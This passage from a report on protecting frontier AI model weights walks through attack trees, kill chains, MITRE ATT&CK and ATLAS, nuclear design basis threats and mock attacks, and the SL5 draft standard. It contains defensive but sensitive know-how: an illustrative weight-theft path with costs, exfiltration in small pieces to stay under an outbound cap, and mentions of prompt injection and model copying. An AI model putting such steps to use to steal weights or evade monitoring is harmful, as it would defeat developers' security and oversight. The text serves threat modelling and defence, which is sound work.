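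Attackers may also change their plans when they meet a new defense. The cheapest-path calculation partly allows for this, since it assumes that the attacker knows every cost and always chooses the best option. Sheyner and colleagues similarly assigned each type of attack a chance of detection and calculated that an intruder who always made the best choice had a 20% chance of taking over the database machine unnoticed. Adding a sensor between the two machines reduced this to 2.5%, the same chance as for an intruder who skips the first machine and attacks the database directly. If they had assumed that the intruder would keep to the old plan, they would have calculated an even lower chance and overstated the sensor's benefit.

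But a real attacker may have to learn the costs by trying. A group could spend $100,000 entering Company A's network, find that it couldn't reach the weights, and spend another $800,000 on the supplier route while staying within OC3's budget. An attacker who fails once may also learn something that makes the next attempt cheaper, which a tree with fixed costs can't show.

No detailed attack tree for stealing a frontier model's weights appears to be public. RAND's list doesn't join its vectors into paths, and Brown and colleagues cover only the last step. There is also little evidence for estimating the costs in such a tree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

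Developers have good reason to keep their attack trees secret, since thieves could use a tree with accurate costs to decide where to start. A regulator could have outside experts review the tree in confidence, add missing branches and hire testers to attempt some of the steps. Without such checks, a developer could meet the requirement by leaving the cheapest path out of its tree.

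## Kill chains and catalogues of attacker techniques

Defenders have spent years recording how real intruders work, so Company A doesn't have to invent every branch of its attack tree. Some defenders organize these records into a *kill chain*, which lists the stages of an intrusion in order. A defender can stop the intrusion at any stage. Others catalogue individual techniques.

### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

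Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term from the US military, which used it for the steps of finding and striking a target. They worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and they divide an intrusion into seven stages:

1. *Reconnaissance.* The intruder chooses targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
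2. *Weaponization.* The intruder builds a file that combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a program for remote access.
3. *Delivery.* The file reaches the target by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. *Exploitation.* The intruder's code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user was tricked into starting it.
5. *Installation.* The code installs a backdoor so that the intruder can come back.
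6. *Command and control.* The backdoor contacts a server that the intruder controls and waits for commands.
7. *Actions on objectives.* The intruder does what the intrusion was for, usually copying data out.

The intruder has to complete every stage, so Hutchins and colleagues conclude that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." In an attack tree, the chain would be a single AND node whose steps happen in order.

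Breaking any one stage stops the attack, but a single control does not always break a stage. If Company A blocks email attachments, the intruder can still deliver the file on a USB stick. To break the delivery stage, the company has to block every delivery method the intruder could use.

An intruder who fails can also try again. Suppose each of the seven stages independently has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of stopping an attempt. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7^7, or about 8%. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 82%.

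Hutchins and colleagues reply that repeated attempts help the defender. Intruders reuse tools because new ones cost money, so each blocked attempt shows the defender what to look for next time. Their evidence is three emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The first two, sent a day apart, mentioned aerospace and missile defense conferences and carried PDFs that exploited a known flaw. The third came almost three weeks later from a new sender, with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day. Microsoft acknowledged that flaw ten days later and didn't fix it until May. But the third email came from the same internet address as the second and contained the same backdoor as both earlier ones, and the company blocked it.

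The case shows that a defender can stop an exploit it has never seen. But this defense depended on the intruder reusing a backdoor unchanged after two failed attempts. An OC5 operation would have the resources to build new tools for each attempt.

The kill chain describes some thefts poorly, because an intruder with a stolen login may not need an exploit or a backdoor, and a bribed engineer can begin at the seventh stage.

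### ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of tactics and techniques used in real intrusions. A tactic is the intruder's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes that one technique can serve several tactics. For example, an intruder can use a stolen login both to enter a network and to stay in it.

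ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order. An intruder might search the network from an engineer's laptop, steal a second password, move to another machine and search again. The kill chain puts all of these steps into its seventh stage, while ATT&CK has a separate tactic for each kind. This makes ATT&CK more useful for analyzing the theft of model weights, where much of the work happens after the intruder gets in.

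MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on October 13, 2026. According to MITRE's October 2026 *Updates*, the part that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also describes 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns. One of the new campaigns is an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, takes much of its structure from ATT&CK and adds techniques such as poisoning training data or copying a model through its answers. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques as of August 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, so the combined total of techniques and sub-techniques grew by more than half in under a year.

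ATT&CK and ATLAS increasingly overlap. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) counts 33 ATT&CK techniques that ATLAS refers to explicitly. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that ATT&CK now includes prompt injection (hidden instructions to a model) and data theft through AI agents.

### From attacker groups to controls

A company can derive controls from ATT&CK in five steps:

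1. Choose the attacker groups most likely to target it.
2. List the techniques those groups have used.
3. Map each technique to controls that counter it.
4. Compare those controls with the ones it already has.
5. Test the result by imitating the attackers.

Rahi and colleagues carried out the first two steps for hospitals. They found 25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. Together these had used 333 techniques, too many for most hospitals to address at once. The researchers then marked 42 as urgent, mainly because many attackers used them or because ATT&CK offered little help in detecting them.

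Company A has no comparable list of groups known to steal model weights, so it could start with criminals who have broken into other companies. For instance, Rahi and colleagues count 67 techniques for FIN7 and 64 for Wizard Spider, two groups that extort money with ransomware. The company could prioritize the techniques that both groups use.

For the third step, Company A can use the mappings that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes from ATT&CK techniques to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The catalogue has about 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). The mappings identify candidate controls, but they don't show how well any of them would work on the company's own systems.

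The table applies the method to the remote intrusion in Company A's attack tree. The details are invented, and the codes refer to the closest entries in SP 800-53.

| Stage | Technique | Controls | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collect engineers' names from conference websites | None | None |
| Weaponization | Build a malicious PDF | None | None |
| Delivery | Email the PDF to an engineer | Email filter (SI-8); staff training (AT-2) | The engineer reports the email |
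| Exploitation | Exploit a flaw in the PDF reader | Fast updates (SI-2); opening attachments in isolation first (SC-44) | The PDF reader starts another program |
| Installation | Add a program that starts at every login | Approved programs only (CM-7); no administrator rights (AC-6) | A new program is set to start at login |
| Command and control | Hide commands in ordinary web traffic | Approved websites only (AC-4); inspection of web traffic (SC-7) | Regular connections to an unfamiliar site |
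| Actions: reach the weights | Take over the engineer's open session | Second approval for full reads (AC-3); automatic logout (AC-12) | An alert on any unapproved attempt to read the file |
| Actions: get the weights out | Send the file in small pieces | Cap on outbound data (SC-7) | An alarm on daily volume |

The physical security key is missing because it wouldn't help against an intruder who waits until the engineer has logged in with it and then uses the open session.

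Company A can do little about the first two stages, which happen outside its network. Every later stage has two controls except the last, where the company relies on the outbound cap alone. The alarm adds little because an intruder can stay below its threshold by sending the file in small enough pieces.

With a cap of 32 kilobytes per second, copying the full terabyte takes a year. Rahi and colleagues found five sustained campaigns that lasted 517 days on average, and four lasted more than a year. These are only five cases, and a campaign may last longer than the intruder stays in any one network. Still, Company A shouldn't assume that an intruder will give up or be caught within a year.

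A developer could keep the weights encrypted and store the key in separate hardware, so that a thief who copied the file would also have to steal the key. It could also place a decoy file next to the real weights and raise an alarm whenever anyone opens it. The decoy is a form of deception, which Hutchins and colleagues list as one of six possible responses at each stage of an attack, along with detecting, denying, disrupting, degrading and destroying.

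Two controls help much less if one failure can disable both. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's breakup disabled two more, and only the last prevented a detonation. In Company A's table, the same boundary hardware might both inspect web traffic and enforce the outbound cap. An intruder who took control of that hardware would defeat controls at two stages.

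### Imitating a known attacker

In the last step, testers copy the documented techniques of a particular attacker group and see how far they get. They have to stay closer to a script than an ordinary hired team, which can use whatever works, so the test is easier to repeat after a software update or to run at two companies for comparison.

Testers who use ATT&CK to reproduce a group's attacks often work from incomplete records. *AutoSUT* (2026), a study of what those records lack for such tests, counts 172 active groups but only 52 campaigns in an earlier version of ATT&CK. For most groups, testers therefore have a list of techniques but no documented operation that shows how they fit together. Testers also have to decide what kind of network to run the techniques on.

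A test can reveal only the techniques that its environment makes possible. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) compares the techniques documented for real groups with those that appeared when researchers imitated the groups in a test network. The comparison excludes techniques that were impossible there, such as attacks on Android phones, which the network did not contain. If Company A tests on a copy of its systems that lacks the supplier's software and the administrators' repair connection, it will learn nothing about attacks through either.

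Scripts for attacks on AI systems are newer. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes initial scenarios in which testers use prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with code planned for public release. These scenarios would help Company A test an AI agent that has access to its servers, but they don't cover the theft of a terabyte of weights.

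Companies can also use such tests to choose security products. MITRE has evaluated products for years. In September 2026, Poireault reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined a British program as MITRE's evaluations faced changes. A good result there would apply only to the product as the testers set it up, so Company A would still have to test its own installation.

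### Why RAND wrote its own list

RAND drew on both ATT&CK and ATLAS in 2024 but did not organize its 38 attack vectors around either, because it wanted to focus on weight theft and avoid terminology that might confuse readers outside the security industry.

Those are good reasons for a study meant partly for policymakers, but they matter less to Company A's security team, which probably already knows ATT&CK's vocabulary and can use its mappings and detection advice. The company could use RAND's list to decide which kinds of attack to consider and ATT&CK to work out the network steps in detail.

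Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued for a catalogue designed for frontier AI. They considered ATLAS a solid starting point but found it had too little detail on frontier models, and suggested reorganizing it around AI-specific goals such as compromising a training pipeline. They wanted it to cover both attacks on models and attacks that use models, and to draw on research as well as real incidents.

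However, they recommended that developers start with a list of functions that every developer must perform, such as protecting against insiders, because this approach was more developed and could also help against unknown threats. Developers would then use the catalogue to check whether those functions covered known attacks.

ATLAS has since grown considerably, although not necessarily where frontier developers need it most. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing to the project's latest phase. They include banks, security firms and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which know most about how someone might try to steal a frontier model.

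Ee and colleagues also urged the owners of such databases to strongly consider restricting public access, because a catalogue could help attackers. MITRE publishes ATLAS openly, which seems reasonable for techniques that attackers already use. Open publication is harder to justify for a detailed account of an attack that only researchers have demonstrated and nobody can yet stop.

### Attacks missing from the catalogues

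*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) objects that the kill chain and ATT&CK are both built from behavior that defenders have already observed. Zhang, who writes about the misuse of openly released models, proposes describing possible attackers in advance by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time horizon. RAND's tiers describe potential thieves in a similar way. Such descriptions can cover attackers nobody has observed, but they don't show which techniques those attackers would use.

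Recent attacks by AI agents partly support the use of these catalogues. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as finding that the agents exploited no new weaknesses and used common tools. The agents were faster and more persistent than earlier attackers. A company that had defended against the known techniques would have been much better prepared, if its controls could keep up with the agents' speed.

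ATLAS also includes techniques that haven't been used in real attacks. MITRE labels each technique feasible, demonstrated or realized, and one that has worked only in research can qualify as feasible. Company A could therefore plan for some attacks before a criminal tries them.

None of this helps much with the most capable states, whose best techniques may be in neither catalogue. RAND's interviews about secret cases provided some of the missing information.

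Even for ordinary intrusions, the public record is uneven. Rahi and colleagues point out that an intruder's preparations leave few traces and so produce few public reports. No reconnaissance technique reached either of their two highest priority levels, but they warn defenders not to conclude from this that reconnaissance is unimportant.

The researchers' own trends need similar caution. They report that techniques for gaining initial access fell from 9.0% of the total in 2017 to zero in 2024, although intruders still had to gain access. They dated each technique by when MITRE first created an entry for an attacker that used it, so a common technique that MITRE had documented early might not have been counted again in later years.

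ATT&CK has little on bribery and physical entry because it mostly describes what happens on computers. A bribed engineer would appear in it mainly as someone using a valid login. Company A might therefore watch for unusual logins but not ask which engineers are in debt or whether one person should be able to approve a full read. By contrast, 12 of RAND's 38 vectors involve spying through people or physical access.

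Sundar (2026) writes in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that MITRE's center is also documenting insiders' methods. SP 800-53 already has families of controls for personnel and physical security. Company A can use those controls now, but it has to decide to look at them, because a list of techniques taken from network intrusions won't lead it to them.

### Counting covered techniques

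The percentage of a catalogue's techniques that a company blocks is a poor guide to whether it would stop a thief. Suppose each of the seven stages has ten possible techniques and Company A blocks nine at every stage. Its coverage is 90%, but a thief who uses the tenth technique each time will meet no controls. If the company instead blocked all ten techniques at one stage and none at the others, its coverage would be only 14%, but it would stop every thief who had to pass through that stage.

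So Company A should care more about which techniques it covers than how many. Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) describes one way to choose. MITRE's team mapped incidents involving the AI agent OpenClaw as sequences of steps and looked for techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. For Company A, getting the weights out is one such technique, since both network paths in its tree depend on it.

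A company can also count a technique as covered when it isn't. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) changed ATT&CK's mitigations into broad categories, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Company A could count this mitigation as in place because it uses security keys. But 三村 reports that version 20 of ATT&CK adds the theft of app-specific passwords, which some services accept from older programs without a second factor. If Company A had left these passwords enabled, an attacker who stole one could log in without a security key.

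The percentage can also change when security hasn't. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. A company that reported its coverage by tactic would have had to recalculate its figures even if it had not changed its defenses.

There is only weak evidence that higher coverage leads to better detection. Rahi and colleagues found that ATT&CK included detection advice for 88% of the techniques used against hospitals. It listed an average of 5.0 sources of evidence for techniques that send data out, but only 0.67 for reconnaissance. They conclude that the advice is weakest where attackers now concentrate their early effort.

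Rahi and colleagues count only two sources of evidence for the Windows command shell, a standard tool for running commands, and treat this as a serious gap. But having more sources doesn't guarantee better detection. A company can easily record every use of the shell. Distinguishing an intruder's commands from an administrator's is hard, and a third source might not help with that.

Version 20 of ATT&CK offers advice in the form of 703 detection strategies, almost as many as its 706 techniques and sub-techniques. But *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* reports that the detection rules organizations write cover only a fraction of the techniques.

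Company A would learn more by recording the stage at which its staff notice each simulated attack. A regulator could require that, in ten out of ten test runs, staff notice the intruder before the intruder starts exfiltrating the weights. Even that result would rule out only a miss rate above about 26%, at 95% confidence and assuming the runs were independent.

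## The design basis threat in nuclear security

Nuclear regulators use a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attacker that a facility must be built to withstand. A company can't determine which attackers it has to stop from a catalogue of techniques. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and expects operators to defend against them "with high assurance."

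The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sets out the method in a 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. The guide defines a design basis threat as the characteristics of insiders or outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage, "against which a physical protection system is designed and evaluated."

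A *threat assessment* is broader than a design basis threat because it covers every credible attacker. Suppose an assessment identifies three activists with bolt cutters, a gang of six with rifles, and a foreign army unit with armored vehicles. The design basis threat might describe only the gang and leave the army unit to the military. The agency's earlier guide, *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), explains that a design basis threat draws on intelligence but is not a statement about actual, prevailing threats.

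A design basis threat has to combine attacker features that could realistically occur together, rather than describe a worst case. The IAEA warns against combining the most extreme features of different attackers, such as by giving a gang an army's vehicles.

A design basis threat describes attackers by several attributes, whereas RAND's tiers rank them on a single scale. The IAEA's model form has separate entries for the number of attackers, funding, help from insiders, weapons, willingness to die, software tools and influence over suppliers. A government can therefore describe an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another.

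### The IAEA's procedure

The IAEA recommends five steps:

1. The government decides who is responsible for what.
2. Its agencies collect information about threats and assess it.
3. The responsible authority chooses which attackers to design against and describes their attributes and capabilities.
4. The regulator and the operators use the description to set requirements and design defenses.
5. The authorities review the assessment and the description, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a major attack or a change in the facility.

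In the third step, the authority first rules out attackers who lack the ability to cause unacceptable harm, or who have neither the motive nor the intention to do so. It is not allowed to rule out an attacker just because the existing fences and guards would stop them. If it did, an operator could later take down the fences, because the design basis threat would not require them. The IAEA also advises caution about ruling out a highly capable attacker who seems to lack a motive.

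The authority then groups the remaining attackers into types and adjusts their capabilities for policy reasons. It usually assumes stronger attackers to allow for uncertainty, but may assume weaker ones after weighing costs against benefits. Finally, it adapts the description to particular sites and asks other agencies and affected parties for comments.

Intelligence agencies, police and the armed forces contribute to the threat assessment. Each operator receives the finished description of potential attackers, works out how they might strike its own site, and submits a security plan. The regulator checks whether the plan would work.

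For less dangerous material, a regulator can instead write a *representative threat statement*. The regulator keeps the threat information to itself and tells operators which measures to install. This is easier for operators to follow. A design basis threat lets them fit their defenses to their own sites, but it demands more expertise from both them and the regulator.

The design basis threat includes insiders both as attackers and as accomplices. A passive insider only provides information, while an active one might open a door or disable an alarm. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that a computer attack alone could remove nuclear material, which, unlike a model's weights, can't be sent over a network. But a computer attack could disable alarms or forge an entry badge for armed intruders, so operators also have to plan for combined computer and physical attacks.

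### The public text of the US rule

The US rule, 10 CFR 73.1, contains two design basis threats. One covers sabotage that could release radiation. The other covers theft of nuclear material in amounts starting at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, both list these threats:

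- an assault by one or more groups, through one or several entry points, using force, stealth or deception
- an internal threat
- a vehicle bomb on land
- a vehicle bomb on water
- a cyber attack

The assault force has military training, automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. Its members are willing to kill or be killed, and they have help from inside the facility, which may include someone who joins the attack.

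The text is detailed enough to mention silencers, but it describes the computer threat only as "a cyber attack," without specifying the hackers' skill, budget or access. Inspectors made 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 of them about cybersecurity, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The agency considered 59 of the 61 to be of very low significance.

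The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the bomb size. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the NRC withholds such details because they could help terrorists. GAO also reports that the NRC set a stricter standard for weapons-usable material than for power plants. Since the two public descriptions are almost identical, most of that difference must be in the secret details. Outsiders can't judge whether the assumed attackers are strong enough, even though they can see what kinds of attack a plant has to withstand.

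The operator's duty is also limited by federal regulations, which since 1967 have exempted plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States." NRC officials told GAO that this provision was originally meant for a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The NRC did not use it to exempt plants from defending against al-Qaeda, but it decided that a private guard force can't reasonably be expected to stop every attack, and it left air attacks mainly to the government. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, the 2007 revision kept this limit, covering attacks from land, water and the internet but not the air. Plants still have to take readily available measures to limit the damage from an air attack.

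The IAEA recommends a similar division, with the state primarily responsible for defending against attackers above a chosen level of capability. This avoids giving operators a duty they could not fulfil, but it protects the public only if the state prepares for those attackers.

### Calculating the chance of stopping an attack

To stop an assault, guards have to reach the attackers in time and then defeat them. Security engineers call the first *interruption* and the second *neutralization*, and multiply their probabilities:

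*P*(stop) = *P*(interruption) × *P*(neutralization)

The second probability is the chance that the guards win once they have arrived in time.

At a hypothetical plant, attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the pumps that cool the reactor, and guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm. A sensor at the fence detects the attackers 90% of the time and leaves the guards enough time to respond. A second sensor, at the pump room door, leaves them only three minutes, which is too little. Guards who arrive in time defeat the attackers 80% of the time.

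The chance of interruption is therefore 90%, and the chance of stopping the attack is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The second sensor doesn't raise either chance, however reliable it is. If it also detected 90% of attackers and the plant included it in the calculation, the chance of at least one alarm would be 99%, and the plant would overestimate its chance of stopping the attack as 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 79%.

The table shows the effect of some changes, assuming that the two sensors fail independently and each detects 90% of attackers unless someone disables it:

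| Change | Interruption | Guards win | Attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| A barrier behind the pump room door adds three minutes | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| Better training helps the guards win more often | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| An insider disables the fence sensor | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| An insider disables the fence sensor, but the plant has the barrier | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Training looks slightly better than the barrier against outsiders alone. The barrier is far more valuable if an insider might disable the first sensor, because it gives guards time to respond to the second sensor. The same barrier outside the fence would be useless, because no guards would be on their way while the attackers cut through it.

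The calculation applies to one path and one kind of attacker. The IAEA tells planners to consider all credible combinations of attackers' attributes, along with the likely paths, the time needed to get past each obstacle and the chance of detection. As with an attack tree, planners should judge the plant's security by its weakest path. They also can't treat two sensors as independent if one computer attack could disable both.

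The 80% is the hardest figure to justify. Engineers can test a sensor hundreds of times, but they can't stage hundreds of gunfights.

### Mock attacks

The closest substitute is a *force-on-force exercise*, in which a mock attack team tries to reach a plant's vital equipment and simulate destroying it. A 2005 law requires these exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Before the NRC redesigned the program in 2004, each plant had one only every eight years.

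To prepare a mock attack on a nuclear plant, NRC inspectors tour the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They design scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons. A second guard force takes part in the exercise while the normal one keeps protecting the plant. The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat.

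The NRC carried out 33 exercises in 2025, at power plants and one fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some but not all of the equipment they need to destroy. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC recorded at most two ineffective exercises a year, and it classed every resulting finding as having very low security significance.

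In an earlier program, mock attackers had achieved their objective at 27 of the 57 plants tested (47%) by 1998, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. The advocacy group says the attackers succeeded even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand, and that the industry then pushed the NRC to end the program. The lower failure rate since then is encouraging, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the older one counts plants instead of exercises, and both the assumed attackers and the rules have changed.

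A good record across the industry is also weak evidence about any one plant, because each plant normally has only two exercises every three years. The hypothetical plant, with its 72% chance of stopping an attack, would pass both about 52% of the time (0.72²). After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe only one exercise, run by the operator, which the same plant would pass 72% of the time.

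GAO staff watched three of these inspections at two sites and found several reasons guards might do better in them than in a real attack. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the date, and the mock attacks usually began soon after the agreed window opened. During one safety check, an employee made gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so strong outer defenses could leave the inner ones untested.

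At one site, attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises. In two, they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether guards had already "killed" them. Some guards had left their posts after counting as many attackers as the design basis threat specified, so a hole in the perimeter was unguarded. Real attackers could have brought more people. The company spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and passed a second inspection.

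GAO reported that the NRC had approved voluntary exercises with attackers stronger than the design basis threat. These exercises would discourage guards from counting attackers, but only plants that had clearly succeeded in their first two exercises could choose them.

### The dispute over the 2003 revision

The NRC strengthened its design basis threat in April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The revised version included more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Terrorists had rarely attacked anything like a nuclear plant, so the NRC's threat analysts relied on other cases. For example, they based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and the bomb on earlier vehicle bombings.

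In January 2003, the analysts sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties. GAO traced what happened to three of its elements:

| Element | Industry's objection | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, and some sites lacked land for barriers | The smaller bomb the industry had proposed | Accepted |
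| Weapons | One weapon would cost up to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several weapons | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | Defenses would cost $2–8 million per site, plus $5 million a year | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring staff |

The industry estimated it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. It also argued that some of the proposed weapons belonged to an "enemy of the United States," so defending against them was the government's responsibility.

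GAO called the NRC's process generally logical and well defined, but objected that NRC analysts had collected the industry's comments while still assessing the threat. It found that they had made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed." This created an appearance of industry influence, although GAO did not claim to have proved that influence caused the changes. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, given for a watchdog group, went further and said GAO's report detailed inappropriate influence.

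NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defenses were reasonable. They said the agency had combined the two analyses to save time after the attacks and had since gone back to assessing the threat first. GAO still wanted a separate office to deal with the industry.

The commissioners also removed two more weapons, a decision that is harder to explain by the intelligence. Their analysts had reported that one had turned up in caches inside the United States and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence to protect its own comparable facilities, and it included weapons that the NRC left out.

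Cost is a legitimate reason to leave a weapon out of the design basis threat, and the IAEA explicitly allows it, but its procedure puts that decision after the threat assessment. An auditor can then compare the assessment with the final design basis threat and see what officials removed to save money. If analysts assess threats and costs together, nobody can tell whether a weapon is missing because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because defending against it is expensive.

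GAO therefore also recommended that the commissioners set explicit criteria for what a private force can't reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC objected that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion and that their reasons were already in their voting records. GAO found that individual commissioners had given different reasons. It later marked the recommendation as implemented, citing the NRC's 2007 rule, *Design Basis Threat*. The current text of 10 CFR 73.1 lists the attackers but contains no such criteria.

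The argument over cost resumed in June 2026, when the NRC proposed replacing many prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the clear aim is to save reactor owners money, and warns that the changes would let them dramatically weaken their defenses.

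The proposal was probably still pending in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major reactor change finalized under the same executive order. The NRC would adopt performance-based rules, which are harder to check than a list of measures, at the same time as it plans to observe fewer mock attacks.

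## Whether AI developers can be given a design basis threat

AI developers choose which attacker to plan for, whereas the state decides this for nuclear operators. The closest AI equivalent to a design basis threat, though it has no legal force, is the SL5 draft standard, version 0.1, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose roughly 50 participants include AI labs, data center operators, chip suppliers and security researchers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims for US labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to.

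The draft assumes only one kind of attacker, RAND's top tier, in which about 1,000 people work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, because a lab that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to start on them now.

Unlike the IAEA's form, RAND's tier has no separate entry for accomplices inside the company. Two developers could therefore plan for the same $1 billion attacker but assume different numbers of accomplices. A rule that two people must approve every full read of the weights might stop an attacker with one accomplice but not one with three.

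### From the attacker to the control

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53. Many controls in that catalogue contain blanks for an organization to fill in. One, for example, requires a diverse set of technologies in components the organization chooses. The draft fills in this blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and it requires at least two in a row from different suppliers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It adds to controls in ten of the catalogue's 20 families and leaves some blanks for developers to fill in.

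The result combines a design basis threat with a representative threat statement, because developers learn both which attacker to expect and which measures to install.

The air-gapped network is an example of a control that follows from the attacker's capabilities. An OC5 operation can have skills years ahead of public knowledge, so a developer can't count on patching every flaw before the attacker exploits it. Any connection between the internet and a machine that can reach the weights is therefore a possible way in. The draft prohibits external connections to the whole network on which a developer builds, trains and runs its protected models. Within that network, the weights are kept in the Weight Enclaves, which run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there.

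A developer that sells access to a model over the internet couldn't run that model on this network. The developer still has to bring in data and code, either of which could contain an attack. The draft requires all outside data to be held in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so this part of the requirement depends on unfinished research.

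The air gap would block the $1 million remote break-in in Company A's attack tree, but not the $2 million bribe. The bribe is 0.2% of an OC5 budget, so the company also needs requirements for its staff.

The draft assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it involves. The obligations increase with the level:

- *SenL-1 and SenL-2:* a nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring
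- *SenL-3:* reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs
- *SenL-4:* interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel
- *SenL-5, for people with custody of the weights:* intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be at SenL-5.

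Suppose a state has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of recruiting any given engineer at Company A, independently of the others. With forty engineers, it has a 55% chance of recruiting at least one and a 19% chance of recruiting at least two. If the company cuts the group to ten, those chances fall to 18% and 1.6%. If better vetting then halves the chance of recruiting each engineer, the chance of recruiting at least two falls to about 0.4%. In practice, the chance of recruiting two is probably higher than this calculation suggests, because a state that had recruited one engineer could ask for an introduction to another.

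Vetting is the weakest part of this requirement. The draft uses a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. It can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, from a later working copy of the standard, offers either a formal government partnership, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority, or the SenL system without the government.

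### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list many unsolved problems, including these:

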